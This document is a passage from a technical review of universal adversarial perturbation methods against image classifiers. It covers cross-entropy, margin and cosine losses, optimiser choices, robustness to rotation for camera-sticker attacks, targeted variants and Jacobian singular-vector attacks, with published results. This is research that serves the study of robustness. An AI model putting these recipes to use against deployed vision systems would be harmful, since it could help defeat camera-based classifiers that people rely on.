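$$\ell = -\log p_y = -f_y + \log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $f_k$ gives $e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j} = p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $k = y$ and nothing otherwise. So

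$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k} = p_k - [k = y],$$

where the bracket is 1 if $k$ is the class $y$ and 0 if it isn't. The gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a vector with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 everywhere else.

If the network gives class $y$ a probability of 0.99, the derivative with respect to that class's logit is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$. If $v$ has already fooled the network and lowered the probability to 0.01, the derivative is $-0.99$. At the level of the logits, one thoroughly fooled image counts as much as 99 confidently classified ones, although fooling that image further doesn't help the attack. Each image's contribution in pixel space also depends on how steeply its logits change with the pixels.

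The chain rule carries this back to the pixels. If $w_k$ is the gradient of logit $k$ at $x + v$, then

$$\nabla_v \ell = \sum_k (p_k - [k=y])\, w_k = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y).$$

The second form holds because $1 - p_y$ is the sum of the other probabilities. DeepFool uses the same vectors $w_k - w_y$ but picks only the one with the nearest boundary, while the cross-entropy gradient sums them all, weighted by probability.

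The two methods differ most in how they weight images. DeepFool takes its longest steps for images far from a boundary and none for images that $v$ already fools. The cross-entropy gradient tends to be largest for images that $v$ already fools and close to zero for images far from a boundary.

### Capping the loss

Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, since $-\log p_y$ grows without bound as $p_y$ approaches zero. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perturbation could in principle maximise the average by driving up the loss of a single image. Suppose one perturbation fools one image out of ten with a loss of 28 and leaves the other nine with a loss near 0, for an average of about 2.8. Another fools those nine images with a loss of 2.1 each and leaves the tenth near 0, for an average of about 1.9. The first perturbation has the higher plain average, although it fools only one image.

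Their remedy is to cap the loss of each image at a value $\beta$:

$$\hat\ell = \min(\ell, \beta).$$

With $\beta = 9$, the two averages become 0.9 and 1.9, which puts them in the right order. The gradient of $\hat\ell$ is unchanged while the loss is below $\beta$ and zero above it, so an image that reaches the cap stops contributing to the average gradient until its loss falls again. This resembles the original algorithm's rule of skipping fooled images, but it takes effect much later, because the cap acts only if $p_y < e^{-9} \approx 0.00012$. The image with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so it keeps its derivative of $-0.99$, and most of the imbalance remains.

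A lower cap on the loss would take effect sooner, which sometimes helps. Suppose images A, B and C from the DeepFool example, with the same $L_2$ budget of 1.5, each have two classes and a logit gap of four times the remaining distance to the boundary. The largest average loss within the budget is about 1.40, at $v = (0.61, 1.37)$. This vector fools B and C by a wide margin but does not fool A. The vector $(1.1, 1.0)$ fools all three, but its average loss is only 1.27. A cap of 9 changes nothing, since no image's loss can exceed 2.5 within this budget. With a cap of 0.8, the average loss is 0.60 at $(0.61, 1.37)$ and reaches the maximum of 0.8 at $(1.1, 1.0)$. Small gradient steps from $v = 0$ on this capped loss end near $(1.05, 0.95)$, which fools all three images.

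But a cap of 0.8 is risky when there are many classes. It drops an image as soon as $p_y$ falls below 0.45, and a class with probability 0.4 can still easily be the most likely of 1,000. Some other class is certain to have a higher probability only when $p_y$ is below 1/1,000, which corresponds to a loss of 6.9. A cap of 9 is above this value, so on ImageNet it only removes images that $v$ already fools.

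Shafahi and colleagues tested the cap by attacking the network Inception-v3. They repeated each setting on five random subsets of the training images and measured accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set. The attack was more successful with $\beta = 9$ than with no cap. Later researchers have kept the value of 9, though some have replaced cross-entropy with losses that treat fooled images differently.

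### Four ways to take the step

The gradient $g$ can be turned into a step in several ways. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), used here to increase the objective, adds $\alpha g$ to the perturbation, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Momentum adds a running sum $u$ of past gradients, so directions that persist from batch to batch build up. Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second for each pixel value. The signed step uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$.

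The table shows the four updates before projection and their results for a $v$ with two pixel values that starts at zero, with $\alpha = 1$ and successive batch gradients of $(0.004, -0.0001)$ and $(0.004, 0.0003)$. It uses the common settings $\mu = \rho_1 = 0.9$ and $\rho_2 = 0.999$.

| Method | Update | $v$ after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $v \leftarrow v + \alpha g$ | (0.008, 0.0002) |
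| Momentum | $u \leftarrow \mu u + g$, then $v \leftarrow v + \alpha u$ | (0.0116, 0.0001) |
| Adam | $u \leftarrow \rho_1 u + (1-\rho_1) g$, $s \leftarrow \rho_2 s + (1-\rho_2) g^2$, then $v \leftarrow v + \alpha\, \hat u / (\sqrt{\hat s} + c)$ | (2, −0.51) |
| Signed step | $v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | (2, 0) |

For Adam, $\hat u = u/(1-\rho_1^t)$ and $\hat s = s/(1-\rho_2^t)$ correct for starting both averages at zero, $t$ is the step number, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam's first step is practically the same as the signed step. On the second step, both methods move the first pixel value, whose gradient is steady, by the same amount, but Adam moves the second value only half as far as the signed step does because that value's gradient has changed sign.

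With gradients this small, SGD would need 2,500 steps to bring the first pixel value to the usual limit of 10, while signed steps would reach it in 10. Momentum speeds up SGD because, with $\mu = 0.9$ and a constant gradient, the running sum grows toward ten times the gradient.

The signed version comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), which attacks single images by repeating signed steps and projections. Liu and colleagues call the universal version SPGD, for stochastic PGD. Their standard run makes 20 passes over 10,000 crafting images in batches of 250, which gives 40 steps per pass and 800 in total. Each step has size 1/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or one unit on the 0–255 scale, and the budget is ten units. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after ten steps, and the remaining 790 can only keep it there or move it back. If $v$ starts at zero,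 its entries stay whole numbers between −10 and 10 on the 0–255 scale, so storing the perturbed image in 8-bit format loses nothing.

### Does the choice of optimiser matter?

Shafahi and colleagues compared the four methods on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, where random guessing would score 10%. They attacked a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer, that classified 95.2% of the clean test images correctly. They crafted each perturbation on 5,000 images in batches of 128, with a maximum-norm budget of 8 and a step size of 1. The perturbation from plain SGD reduced accuracy to 42.56%, while momentum reduced it to 13.08%, Adam to 13.30% and the signed step to 13.79%.

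The differences among the last three are too small to rank them. The large gap between them and SGD probably comes more from step length than from direction. All four methods used the same step size, and momentum, which uses the raw gradient as SGD does, did as well as the methods that rescale it. Shafahi and colleagues say that the rescaling methods converge faster and are less sensitive to the step size. SGD might have caught up with a larger step size.

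On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues combined momentum with the signed step, using a decay factor of 0.9. Compared with plain SPGD, this raised the fooling rate on the network used to craft the perturbation by 1.0 point for AlexNet, 1.5 for GoogLeNet, 2.1 for ResNet-152, 3.4 for VGG-19 and 4.0 for VGG-16. Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, came within half a point of ordinary momentum on every network. Only the VGG gains are clearly larger than the expected variation between runs.

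Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a similar comparison on a harder task, in which the perturbation has to survive rotation and other distortions. SGD with momentum had the highest success rate, 63.1%, while the four alternatives, including Adam, scored between 58.3% and 62.3%. But when they repeated the SGD attack ten times, its results had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so this ranking could easily be due to chance. In 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose Adam over signed steps because their method also alters the network's weights and the images during the attack, and they expected Adam to cope better with a changing objective.

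### Results on ImageNet

Shafahi and colleagues compared signed steps with the original algorithm on the same 5,000 training images, giving each method a maximum-norm budget of 10 and ten passes. They ran the original algorithm themselves because the 2016 paper reports fooling rates and they wanted accuracies. The table gives accuracy on the validation images. Inception-v1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

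| Network | Clean images | Original algorithm | Signed gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 78% | – | 20.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8% | – | 16.4% |

Although both methods made the same number of passes, the original algorithm used more computation, took about 13 times as long on average, and still left accuracy much higher. The comparison doesn't show how far the original algorithm would have lowered accuracy with more passes. It also left accuracy higher on smaller datasets, with 20.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 13.9% for the gradient method, and 24.9% compared with 5.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

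Two later groups repeated the comparison on five networks, using 10,000 crafting images. SPGD had a higher fooling rate than the original algorithm on every network, by 9 to 17 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' runs and by 12 to 33 points in those of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. On ResNet-152, the two groups reported similar rates for SPGD (90.8% and 90.3%) but very different rates for the original algorithm (79.4% and 57.4%). The size of SPGD's advantage is therefore much less certain than the fact that it has one.

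### What the convergence guarantee covers

Shafahi and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method builds on stochastic gradient steps, which come with a convergence guarantee if the step size decreases. They cite Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal for this. The theorem requires step sizes $\alpha_t$ that satisfy

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

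The sequence $\alpha_t = 1/t$ does, since its sum grows without limit while the sum of its squares is about 1.64. The first condition lets the run travel as far as it needs to, and the second makes the noise from random batches die out. The theorem also assumes that the objective is bounded in the direction of optimisation, that its gradient changes smoothly, and that the batch gradient is about right on average with limited variance. The conclusion, written for the average loss $J$, is

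$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(v_t)\|_2^2 = 0.$$

The expected gradient must eventually come arbitrarily close to zero. The gradient is zero at stationary points, which include local maxima and saddle points as well as the global maximum. So the theorem does not guarantee finding the perturbation with the highest average loss, and even that perturbation may not have the highest fooling rate, as in the example with images A, B and C.

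With a fixed step size $\alpha$, the guarantee is weaker. If the batch gradient is unbiased and $\alpha$ is small enough, the average over the first $K$ steps satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(v_t)\|_2^2 \ \le\ \alpha C M + \frac{2\,(J_{\max} - J(v_1))}{\alpha K},$$

where $C$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, $M$ limits the noise, and $J_{\max}$ is an upper bound on $J$. With a cap on the loss, $J_{\max}$ can simply be $\beta$. The second term vanishes as $K$ grows, but the first doesn't. A smaller step lowers this floor and takes longer to reach it.

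Even this weaker result doesn't cover SPGD as researchers usually run it, because SPGD takes the sign of the batch gradient, which can point the wrong way on average. Suppose three images have gradients of $3$, $-1$ and $-1$ for some pixel value. The average gradient is $+1/3$, so increasing the pixel value raises the average loss. Signed steps on one random image at a time would, on average, increase the pixel value once and decrease it twice in every three steps, which lowers the average loss. Larger batches make this rarer, though small batches and signed steps also cause other problems on new images. A signed step also stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, whereas the theorem requires steps that shrink with the gradient.

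The projection also departs from the cited theorems, which are about unconstrained steps. If the best $v$ lies on the edge of the budget, the gradient there is usually nonzero and points outwards, and the projection cancels the step. The objective also isn't smooth, because many networks have kinks where a unit switches on or off, and the cap adds another where an image's loss reaches $\beta$. The case for SPGD therefore rests on its measured results.

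### Perturbations that survive rotation and scaling

All of these methods assume that the attacker can add $v$ to the image exactly as computed. Xu and Singh consider an attacker who puts the perturbation on a camera lens as a sticker, where it may end up slightly rotated, shifted or faded. They tested such changes on Inception-v3 with random rotations of up to 10 degrees, combined with small shifts, shears and changes in scale, brightness and contrast. After these changes, a perturbation from the original algorithm fooled only 13.6% of images on average, roughly what random noise achieves on other ImageNet networks.

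To make a perturbation that survives, they average the loss over transformations as well as over images:

$$\frac{1}{|B|\,n}\sum_{i \in B}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \tau_j(v),\, y_i).$$

Each $\tau_j$ is a random transformation applied only to the perturbation, not to the image $x_i$. The gradient has to pass back through $\tau_j$, so the transformation must be differentiable almost everywhere. Rotation meets this condition if one interpolates between neighbouring pixels.

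One way to maximise this average is SGD with momentum, which Xu and Singh use as a baseline. Their own method, RobustUAP, returns to the structure of the original algorithm but uses batches instead of single images. It skips a batch if $v$ already works on it under enough of the sampled transformations. Otherwise, it takes signed steps in an inner loop to find an addition that makes $v$ work, then adds the result to $v$ and projects. The inequality in the printed pseudocode's stopping tests is reversed, so the loops would end while robustness is below its target. The accompanying text describes the intended rule, which is to stop once robustness has reached the target.

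The number of transformations per batch comes from a standard bound on sampling error. To estimate a proportion to within $\psi$ with probability at least $1 - \phi$, $n \ge \ln(2/\phi)/(2\psi^2)$ samples are enough. With both values at 0.05, this gives $200 \times \ln 40 \approx 737.8$, so each batch uses 738 transformations.

The table gives the share of random transformations after which a perturbation still fooled more than 60% of 1,000 test images, the threshold for success. The second column gives results for the original algorithm with its DeepFool step replaced by a search for a perturbation that survives transformation.

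| Transformation of $v$ | Original algorithm | Original with robust steps | SGD with momentum | RobustUAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 38.8% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotation by up to 20° | 0.0% | 2.9% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| The combination above | 0.0% | 2.9% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

Averaging the loss over transformations accounts for most of the improvement, since it alone raises SGD from 0% to between 63% and 70% in the two harder cases. RobustUAP improves on this but takes longer, running for 118 minutes on the combined transformations compared with 32 for SGD. When Xu and Singh limited it to the same time as SGD, its lead shrank to 8.9 points on the combination and 3.0 on rotation, which is about the same as SGD's variation between runs or smaller. However, SGD's success rate levelled off at about 65% even with five times as many steps.

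Making a perturbation robust to transformations also makes it somewhat less effective when no transformation is applied. In this setting, with the same $L_2$ budget, the original algorithm fooled 95.5% of the test images, RobustUAP 91.3% and SGD 85.6%.

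## Which loss function should the gradient steps maximize?

The projected gradient loop works with any differentiable function of $v$, so an attacker can replace the cross-entropy without changing the batches, the steps or the projection. The obvious reason to do so is that the images $v$ already fools contribute the most to the cross-entropy. Most of the replacements date from 2020 to 2022.

If a loss $\ell$ depends on the image only through the logits $f_k$ at $x + v$, the chain rule gives

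$$\nabla_v \ell = \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is again the gradient of logit $k$ at $x+v$. The $w_k$ come from the network and are the same for every loss. Only the derivatives $\partial \ell/\partial f_k$ differ, and their combined length shows how strongly an image pulls on the update. Every loss below is a quantity to maximise. Most papers print the negative and minimise it.

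### Logit and margin losses

The simplest replacement is the logit loss, $\ell = -f_y$. Its derivative is $-1$ for the label $y$ and zero for every other class, so every image contributes $-w_y$ with equal weight at the logit level, whether or not $v$ has fooled it. Its weakness is that it ignores the other classes. If $v$ changes the logits from $(8, 4, 1)$ to $(5, 1, -2)$, the logit loss rises by 3, but the prediction and the probabilities stay the same.

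The margin loss compares $y$ with its strongest rival:

$$\ell = \min\left(\max_{i \neq y} f_i - f_y,\ \kappa\right).$$

The margin loss is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $y$, capped at $\kappa$. It is negative while the network still predicts $y$ and positive once another class has a higher logit. Below the cap, its gradient is $w_j - w_y$, where $j$ is the class with the largest logit other than $y$, and above the cap the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues adapted this loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack on single images and used it in a 2020 method that later papers call DF-UAP. A DeepFool step follows a vector of the same form.

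The cap $\kappa$ determines which images contribute to the gradient. With $\kappa = 0$, an image stops contributing as soon as $v$ fools it, as in the original algorithm. With a very large $\kappa$, every image keeps contributing. Suppose again that images A, B and C from the DeepFool example each have two classes and a logit gap of four times the distance to their boundary. Without a cap, the gradient always points along the sum of the three directions, $(1.6, 1.8)$, and the run ends at about $(0.997, 1.121)$. This fools B and C but misses A by 0.003. With $\kappa = 0.4$, all three images reach the cap at $(1.1, 1.0)$. Small steps lead there because the capped average has no other local maxima when each image has two classes and a flat boundary. On real networks, it may have others.

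The untargeted form of DF-UAP uses the true label as $y$. An image that the network already misclassifies therefore starts with a positive margin. If $\kappa$ is small, that image contributes little or nothing to the optimization, although changing its predicted label would still raise the fooling rate. Using the network's prediction on the clean image as $y$ avoids this problem.

### Cosine similarity between logits

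In 2021, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, proposed a loss that needs no label. Write $f^0$ for the logits of the clean image and $f$ for those of the perturbed one. Their method, Cos-UAP, minimises the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors, so the quantity to maximise is $\ell = -S$ with

$$S = \frac{f^0 \cdot f}{\|f^0\|_2\,\|f\|_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f} = -\frac{1}{\|f\|_2}\left(\frac{f^0}{\|f^0\|_2} - S\,\frac{f}{\|f\|_2}\right).$$

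The bracket contains a unit vector minus its component along $f$. The remainder is perpendicular to $f$ and has length $\sin\theta$, so the full derivative has length $\sin\theta / \|f\|_2$. For a given $\|f\|_2$, an image contributes most to the gradient when $v$ has rotated its logits by 90 degrees, and very little when $v$ has barely rotated them.

At $v = 0$ the two vectors coincide, so $\theta$ is zero, and so is the gradient for every image. The published algorithm starts at this point and, in exact arithmetic, would never leave it. A program therefore needs a small random start or has to rely on rounding errors, which Adam can scale up into full-sized steps.

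Adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the link between a lower cosine and a changed label is empirical.

### Two images under each loss

Suppose two images have the same clean logits, $(8, 4, 1)$, where the first class is $y$. Under the current $v$, the first image has logits $(8, 1, 4)$, so the network still gives $y$ a probability of 0.981. The second has logits $(1, 8, 4)$, which give $y$ a probability of only 0.0009. All three vectors have length 9, so the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed logits is $72/81 = 0.889$ for the first image and $44/81 = 0.543$ for the second.

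The table also includes the relative cross-entropy, another loss listed in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. This is the ordinary cross-entropy computed on $f - f^0$ instead of $f$. For an image that $v$ hasn't affected, all the differences are zero and the softmax gives every class the same probability, so the derivative for $y$ is close to $-1$ however confident the network was.

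| Loss | Value, confident image | Gradient length | Value, fooled image | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.019 | 0.026 | 7.02 | 1.40 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 3.05 | 1.35 | 11.31 | 1.27 |
| Logit | −8 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Margin, $\kappa = 0$ | −4 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin, $\kappa = 10$ | −4 | 1.41 | 7 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | −0.889 | 0.051 | −0.543 | 0.093 |

Signed steps and Adam both rescale the batch gradient, so the absolute gradient lengths matter little, but the ratio between images does matter. In a batch of nine such confident images and one fooled image, the fooled image accounts for about 86% of the total gradient length under cross-entropy, 17% under the cosine loss, 10% under the logit loss and none under the margin loss with $\kappa = 0$. The usual cap of 9 on the cross-entropy does not change the 86% figure, because the fooled image's loss is only 7.02.

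The directions differ as well. For the confident image, the cosine derivative is $(-0.011, -0.038, 0.032)$. It barely lowers the logit of $y$, and mostly lowers the second class's logit and raises the third's, continuing the change that $v$ began.

With a small $\kappa$, the late steps of a margin loss depend only on the images that are hardest to fool, and some images are hard to fool whatever $v$ is. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG-16 with the cosine loss. Each failed to fool between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images, and any two shared at least 1,028 of these failures. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be below 40. The resistant images tended to have strong edges, high contrast or repetitive patterns. Using the last steps on them may gain little.

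### Features instead of logits

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, moved the cosine loss back by one layer. They compare the last-layer features $h$, the vector that the network's final linear layer turns into logits:

$$\ell = -\frac{h(x) \cdot h(x+v)}{\|h(x)\|_2\,\|h(x+v)\|_2}.$$

The derivative has the same form as before with $h$ in place of $f$, so it is still weighted by $\sin\theta$, and the gradient is still zero at $v = 0$.

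Ye and colleagues chose the feature layer because of neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer features to cluster around one mean per class late in training. If images of a class have almost the same features, a perturbation that moves the features of one image should move those of the rest. They also expect the feature layer to offer more directions of attack than the logits. But neural collapse concerns images within a class, and a universal perturbation has to work across all 1,000 classes, so neural collapse explains at most part of the effect. Ye and colleagues also found that the features cluster more tightly after the attack, but they grouped the perturbed images' features by predicted class, which tends to make the clusters look tight by construction.

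Minimizing the feature cosine may also spend part of the perturbation budget on changes that don't affect the output. ResNet-152 has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. Moving along them lowers the feature cosine without changing any prediction. Whether this wastes much of the budget in practice has to be measured.

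### Strengthening the images first

Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), kept the logit loss and changed the images. Their method, AT-UAP, combines a per-image attack with a universal one:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_{x_i^*}\ \ell(x_i^* + v,\, y_i),$$

where $x_i^*$ must stay close to $x_i$. The inner step is an adversarial attack in reverse. For each image in the batch, it takes ten small steps with momentum that raise the logit of the correct label, up to an $L_2$ distance of 4. The outer step then updates $v$ with Adam on these strengthened images. The idea is that a $v$ that beats them will rely less on fragile features of the particular crafting images.

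The printed formula for the inner step leaves out $v$, so the step strengthens the label of the clean image without responding to the current perturbation and only approximates the inner minimum. Because the logit loss weights all images equally, this strengthening changes the points at which the network computes $w_y$ but not each image's weight in the average.

Li and colleagues add a second term meant to make the network's responses to different perturbed images more similar. They scale each logit vector in the batch to length 1, make these vectors the columns of a matrix $A$, and compute $\log\det(A^{T}A)$. For two images with cosine $S$ between their logits, this equals $\log(1 - S^2)$, which is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and falls without limit as they align. At $S = 0.8$ it is −1.0, and at $S = 0.99$ it is −3.9. Li and colleagues say they aim to minimise this term, but their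 printed formula adds it, with a weight of 0.05, to an objective that is maximised over $v$. This would push the responses apart, so an implementation needs to subtract the term instead.

Li and colleagues ran each version five times on five networks, crafting on ImageNet training images:

| Version | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added instead | 96.3% | 89.1% | 94.5% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
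| Strengthened images | 96.6% | 90.4% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| Strengthened images and second term | 97.0% | 90.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 91.5% |

The noise in the first row has the same $L_2$ norm as the per-image changes, so it controls for their size. Strengthening gains about two points on the VGG networks and very little on AlexNet and ResNet-152. The second term adds 0.4 to 0.7 points, which on ResNet-152 is less than the standard deviation between runs.

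The per-image step matters far more when the attacker has no photographs. In that setting, Li and colleagues started from a grey image with slight noise and optimised it towards a random label. The resulting perturbations fooled the five networks 88% of the time on average, compared with 32% when Gaussian noise replaced the optimised images.

### Turning each loss into a targeted attack

To send images to a chosen class $t$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and reverses the sign:

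| Loss | Untargeted: maximise | Targeted: maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | $\log p_t$ |
| Logit | $-f_y$ | $f_t$ |
| Margin | $\min(\max_{i\neq y} f_i - f_y,\ \kappa)$ | $\min(f_t - \max_{i \neq t} f_i,\ \kappa)$ |
| Feature cosine | $-\cos(h(x), h(x+v))$ | $-\cos(h(x), h(x+v)) + f_t$ |

The change reverses the weighting problem of the cross-entropy, because the derivative for the target logit is now $1 - p_t$. If $t$ is the second class in the earlier example, the image with logits $(1, 8, 4)$ is already classified as $t$ and gets a weight of 0.019, while the one with $(8, 1, 4)$ gets 0.999. Targeted cross-entropy gives the most weight to images that are far from being classified as $t$, so replacing it should matter less. Consistent with this, *Comparative Evaluation* found that the targeted variants of the cross-entropy perform about equally.

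A cosine loss has no label to swap for a target class, and reversing its sign would only make $v$ preserve the clean output. Ye and colleagues therefore add the target logit $f_t$ as a separate term. Their formula adds it to a loss that the attack minimises, which would lower $f_t$, so the table uses the sign the method requires.

Zhang and colleagues tested three targeted losses for DF-UAP: the target logit alone, the margin loss, and a variant of the margin loss with the same cap but no gradient through the rival logits. The variant raises only $f_t$ and uses the rival logits only to determine when an image has reached the cap. They ran each loss five times with "sea lion" as the target, and the table gives the average targeted success.

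| Loss | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 47.1% | 56.9% | 79.0% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Margin | 57.6% | 57.9% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 71.4% |
| Margin, target gradient only | 49.4% | 58.4% | 82.8% | 72.3% | 70.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the variant generally does best, and they adopted it. It has the highest untargeted fooling rate on all five networks. But the attack is meant to be targeted, and the plain margin loss has a higher targeted success rate on three of the five, including by 8 points on AlexNet. The other differences are mostly within one or two standard deviations, and the comparison uses a single target class, which is a narrow basis for choosing a loss.

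The choice of target class matters more than these differences. On VGG-16, Ye and colleagues compared FG-UAP, which uses their targeted loss, with DF-UAP on ten randomly chosen classes. DF-UAP's targeted success ranged from 24% to 82%, averaging 69%, and FG-UAP's ranged from 73% to 84%, averaging 79%. Two classes account for four fifths of the total gap. On the other eight, FG-UAP leads by 2.6 points on average. The two methods also used different numbers of steps, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

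### Untargeted losses that find a target anyway

Neither cosine loss refers to a class, but both tend to push images toward a single one. On VGG-16, Cos-UAP changed 97.4% of the labels, and the network classified 90.1% of all the images as "brain coral". With FG-UAP, it gave that label to 93.3%. On each of the nine networks that Ye and colleagues attacked, the most frequent label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. The share of images with that label ranged from 35% on AlexNet to 93% on the VGG networks.

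Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested that such dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this with random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of VGG-16's predictions. Only 0.1% of images were classified as "brain coral", no more than an even spread over the classes would give. The test isn't conclusive, because noise may not reach the regions that a crafted perturbation does. But they also found that when all the crafting images come from a single class, the dominant label changes with that class, which is hard to explain if labels dominate because their regions are large and fixed.

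Their explanation is that the perturbation dominates the network's response. The logits of $v$ alone rank the classes in almost the same order as the average logits of the perturbed images. The untargeted form of DF-UAP deliberately lets the gradient pass through the rival logit too, so that the algorithm can find a dominant class without one being specified.

This suggests directly maximising the cosine between the logits of $v$ alone and those of $x + v$. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tried this loss in the same loop. It matched the ordinary cosine loss on AlexNet and GoogLeNet but was 2.8 points worse on VGG-16, 5.3 on VGG-19 and 10.0 on ResNet-152. Combining the two losses also did worse than the ordinary one alone. Dominance seems to be a by-product of a successful attack, and optimising for it directly doesn't help.

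### What changed besides the loss

Few published comparisons between methods vary only the loss. Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the logit loss and the clipped cross-entropy this way, using the same signed-gradient loop, 10,000 images, batch size, step size and number of passes for both.

| Loss | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped cross-entropy | 96.0% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 90.8% |
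| Logit | 95.2% | 88.9% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 90.8% |

The averages are 92.8% and 92.5%. Li and colleagues and the DF-UAP paper both argue that the cross-entropy gives lower fooling rates because it involves the logits of all classes, but the logit loss has no advantage here. The images are weighted unequally, but this apparently does little harm when the attack is untargeted and the batches hold 250 images. One possible reason is that an image well past its boundary still pulls $v$ towards the dominant label, which helps fool the others.

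The evidence for the cosine loss over the margin loss is less clear-cut. Zhang, Benz and colleagues compare their results with those in the DF-UAP paper and report a lead of 0.1 points (ResNet-152) to 3.1 points (VGG-16). But the DF-UAP loop rescales $v$ to the full budget after every step, whereas theirs clips it, and the margin loss used true labels. Either difference could account for a point or two. *Comparative Evaluation* (2023) removed these confounds by running all its losses in one loop. It found that the cosine loss had the highest overall fooling rate in untargeted attacks, while the margin loss did consistently well in both untargeted and targeted attacks. This is the best evidence for the cosine loss, though the study didn't test the feature cosine used in FG-UAP.

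The comparison between FG-UAP and Cos-UAP changes the most factors at once. Ye and colleagues copied the Cos-UAP figures for five convolutional networks and report gains of 1.0 to 1.4 points on four of them and 5.4 on ResNet-152. Cos-UAP ran for 1,000 steps, while FG-UAP made ten passes over 50,000 images in batches of 32, or about 15,600 steps. Ye and colleagues also appear to have crafted the FG-UAP perturbations on the same validation images they used to measure the fooling rate. A smaller run, with one image per class and about 630 steps, partly addresses these concerns. FG-UAP still beat the Cos-UAP figures, by less than a point on four networks and by 4.6 points on ResNet-152.

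On vision transformers, Ye and colleagues report that the feature loss beat the logit cosine loss by about two points on the two smaller DeiT models and by 16 on the largest, DeiT-B (85.6% against 69.3%). They don't report variation between runs, and it is unclear how much they tuned Cos-UAP for these networks. Still, 16 points is many times the usual variation between runs on convolutional networks, so the choice between logits and features may matter more on transformers than on the older networks used in most of these tests.

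## How do singular vectors of a layer's Jacobian give a universal perturbation?

Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the $v$ that most changes the output of a hidden layer, often one close to the image, and expect the later layers to carry that change through to the prediction. Their method uses neither labels nor a loss function, whereas the gradient methods all use losses measured at or near the network's output. They released it in 2017 and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2018.

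### The Jacobian argument

Let $h(x)$ be the output of the chosen layer, a vector with one entry for each of the layer's units. The Jacobian $A(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of these outputs with respect to the pixel values. It has a row for every unit and a column for every pixel value. If $v$ is small,

$$h(x+v) - h(x) \approx A(x)\,v.$$

Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore maximise $\|A(x)v\|_q$ over all $v$ with $\|v\|_p = \varepsilon$. The $p$-norm limits the perturbation, and the $q$-norm measures the change in the layer. Doubling $v$ doubles $A(x)v$, so they can solve the problem for $\|v\|_p = 1$ and multiply the solution by $\varepsilon$. The unit-norm solution is a $(p,q)$-singular vector of $A(x)$, and the maximum it attains is the $(p,q)$-singular value. When $p = q = 2$, these are the ordinary singular vector and singular value.

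A universal perturbation has to disturb the layer for many images at once, so the quantity to maximise becomes a sum over a batch:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b} \|A(x_i)\,v\|_q^q.$$

The $q$-th power of a vector's $q$-norm is a sum with one term per entry, so adding $\|A(x_i)v\|_q^q$ over the images gives $\|Av\|_q^q$, where $A$ is the matrix made by stacking $A(x_1), \dots, A(x_b)$ vertically. The universal problem is therefore the single-image problem with $A$ in place of $A(x_i)$.

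This calculation computes all the Jacobians at the clean images and never evaluates the network at $x+v$, whereas DeepFool and the gradient methods repeatedly recompute gradients there.

### The generalised power method

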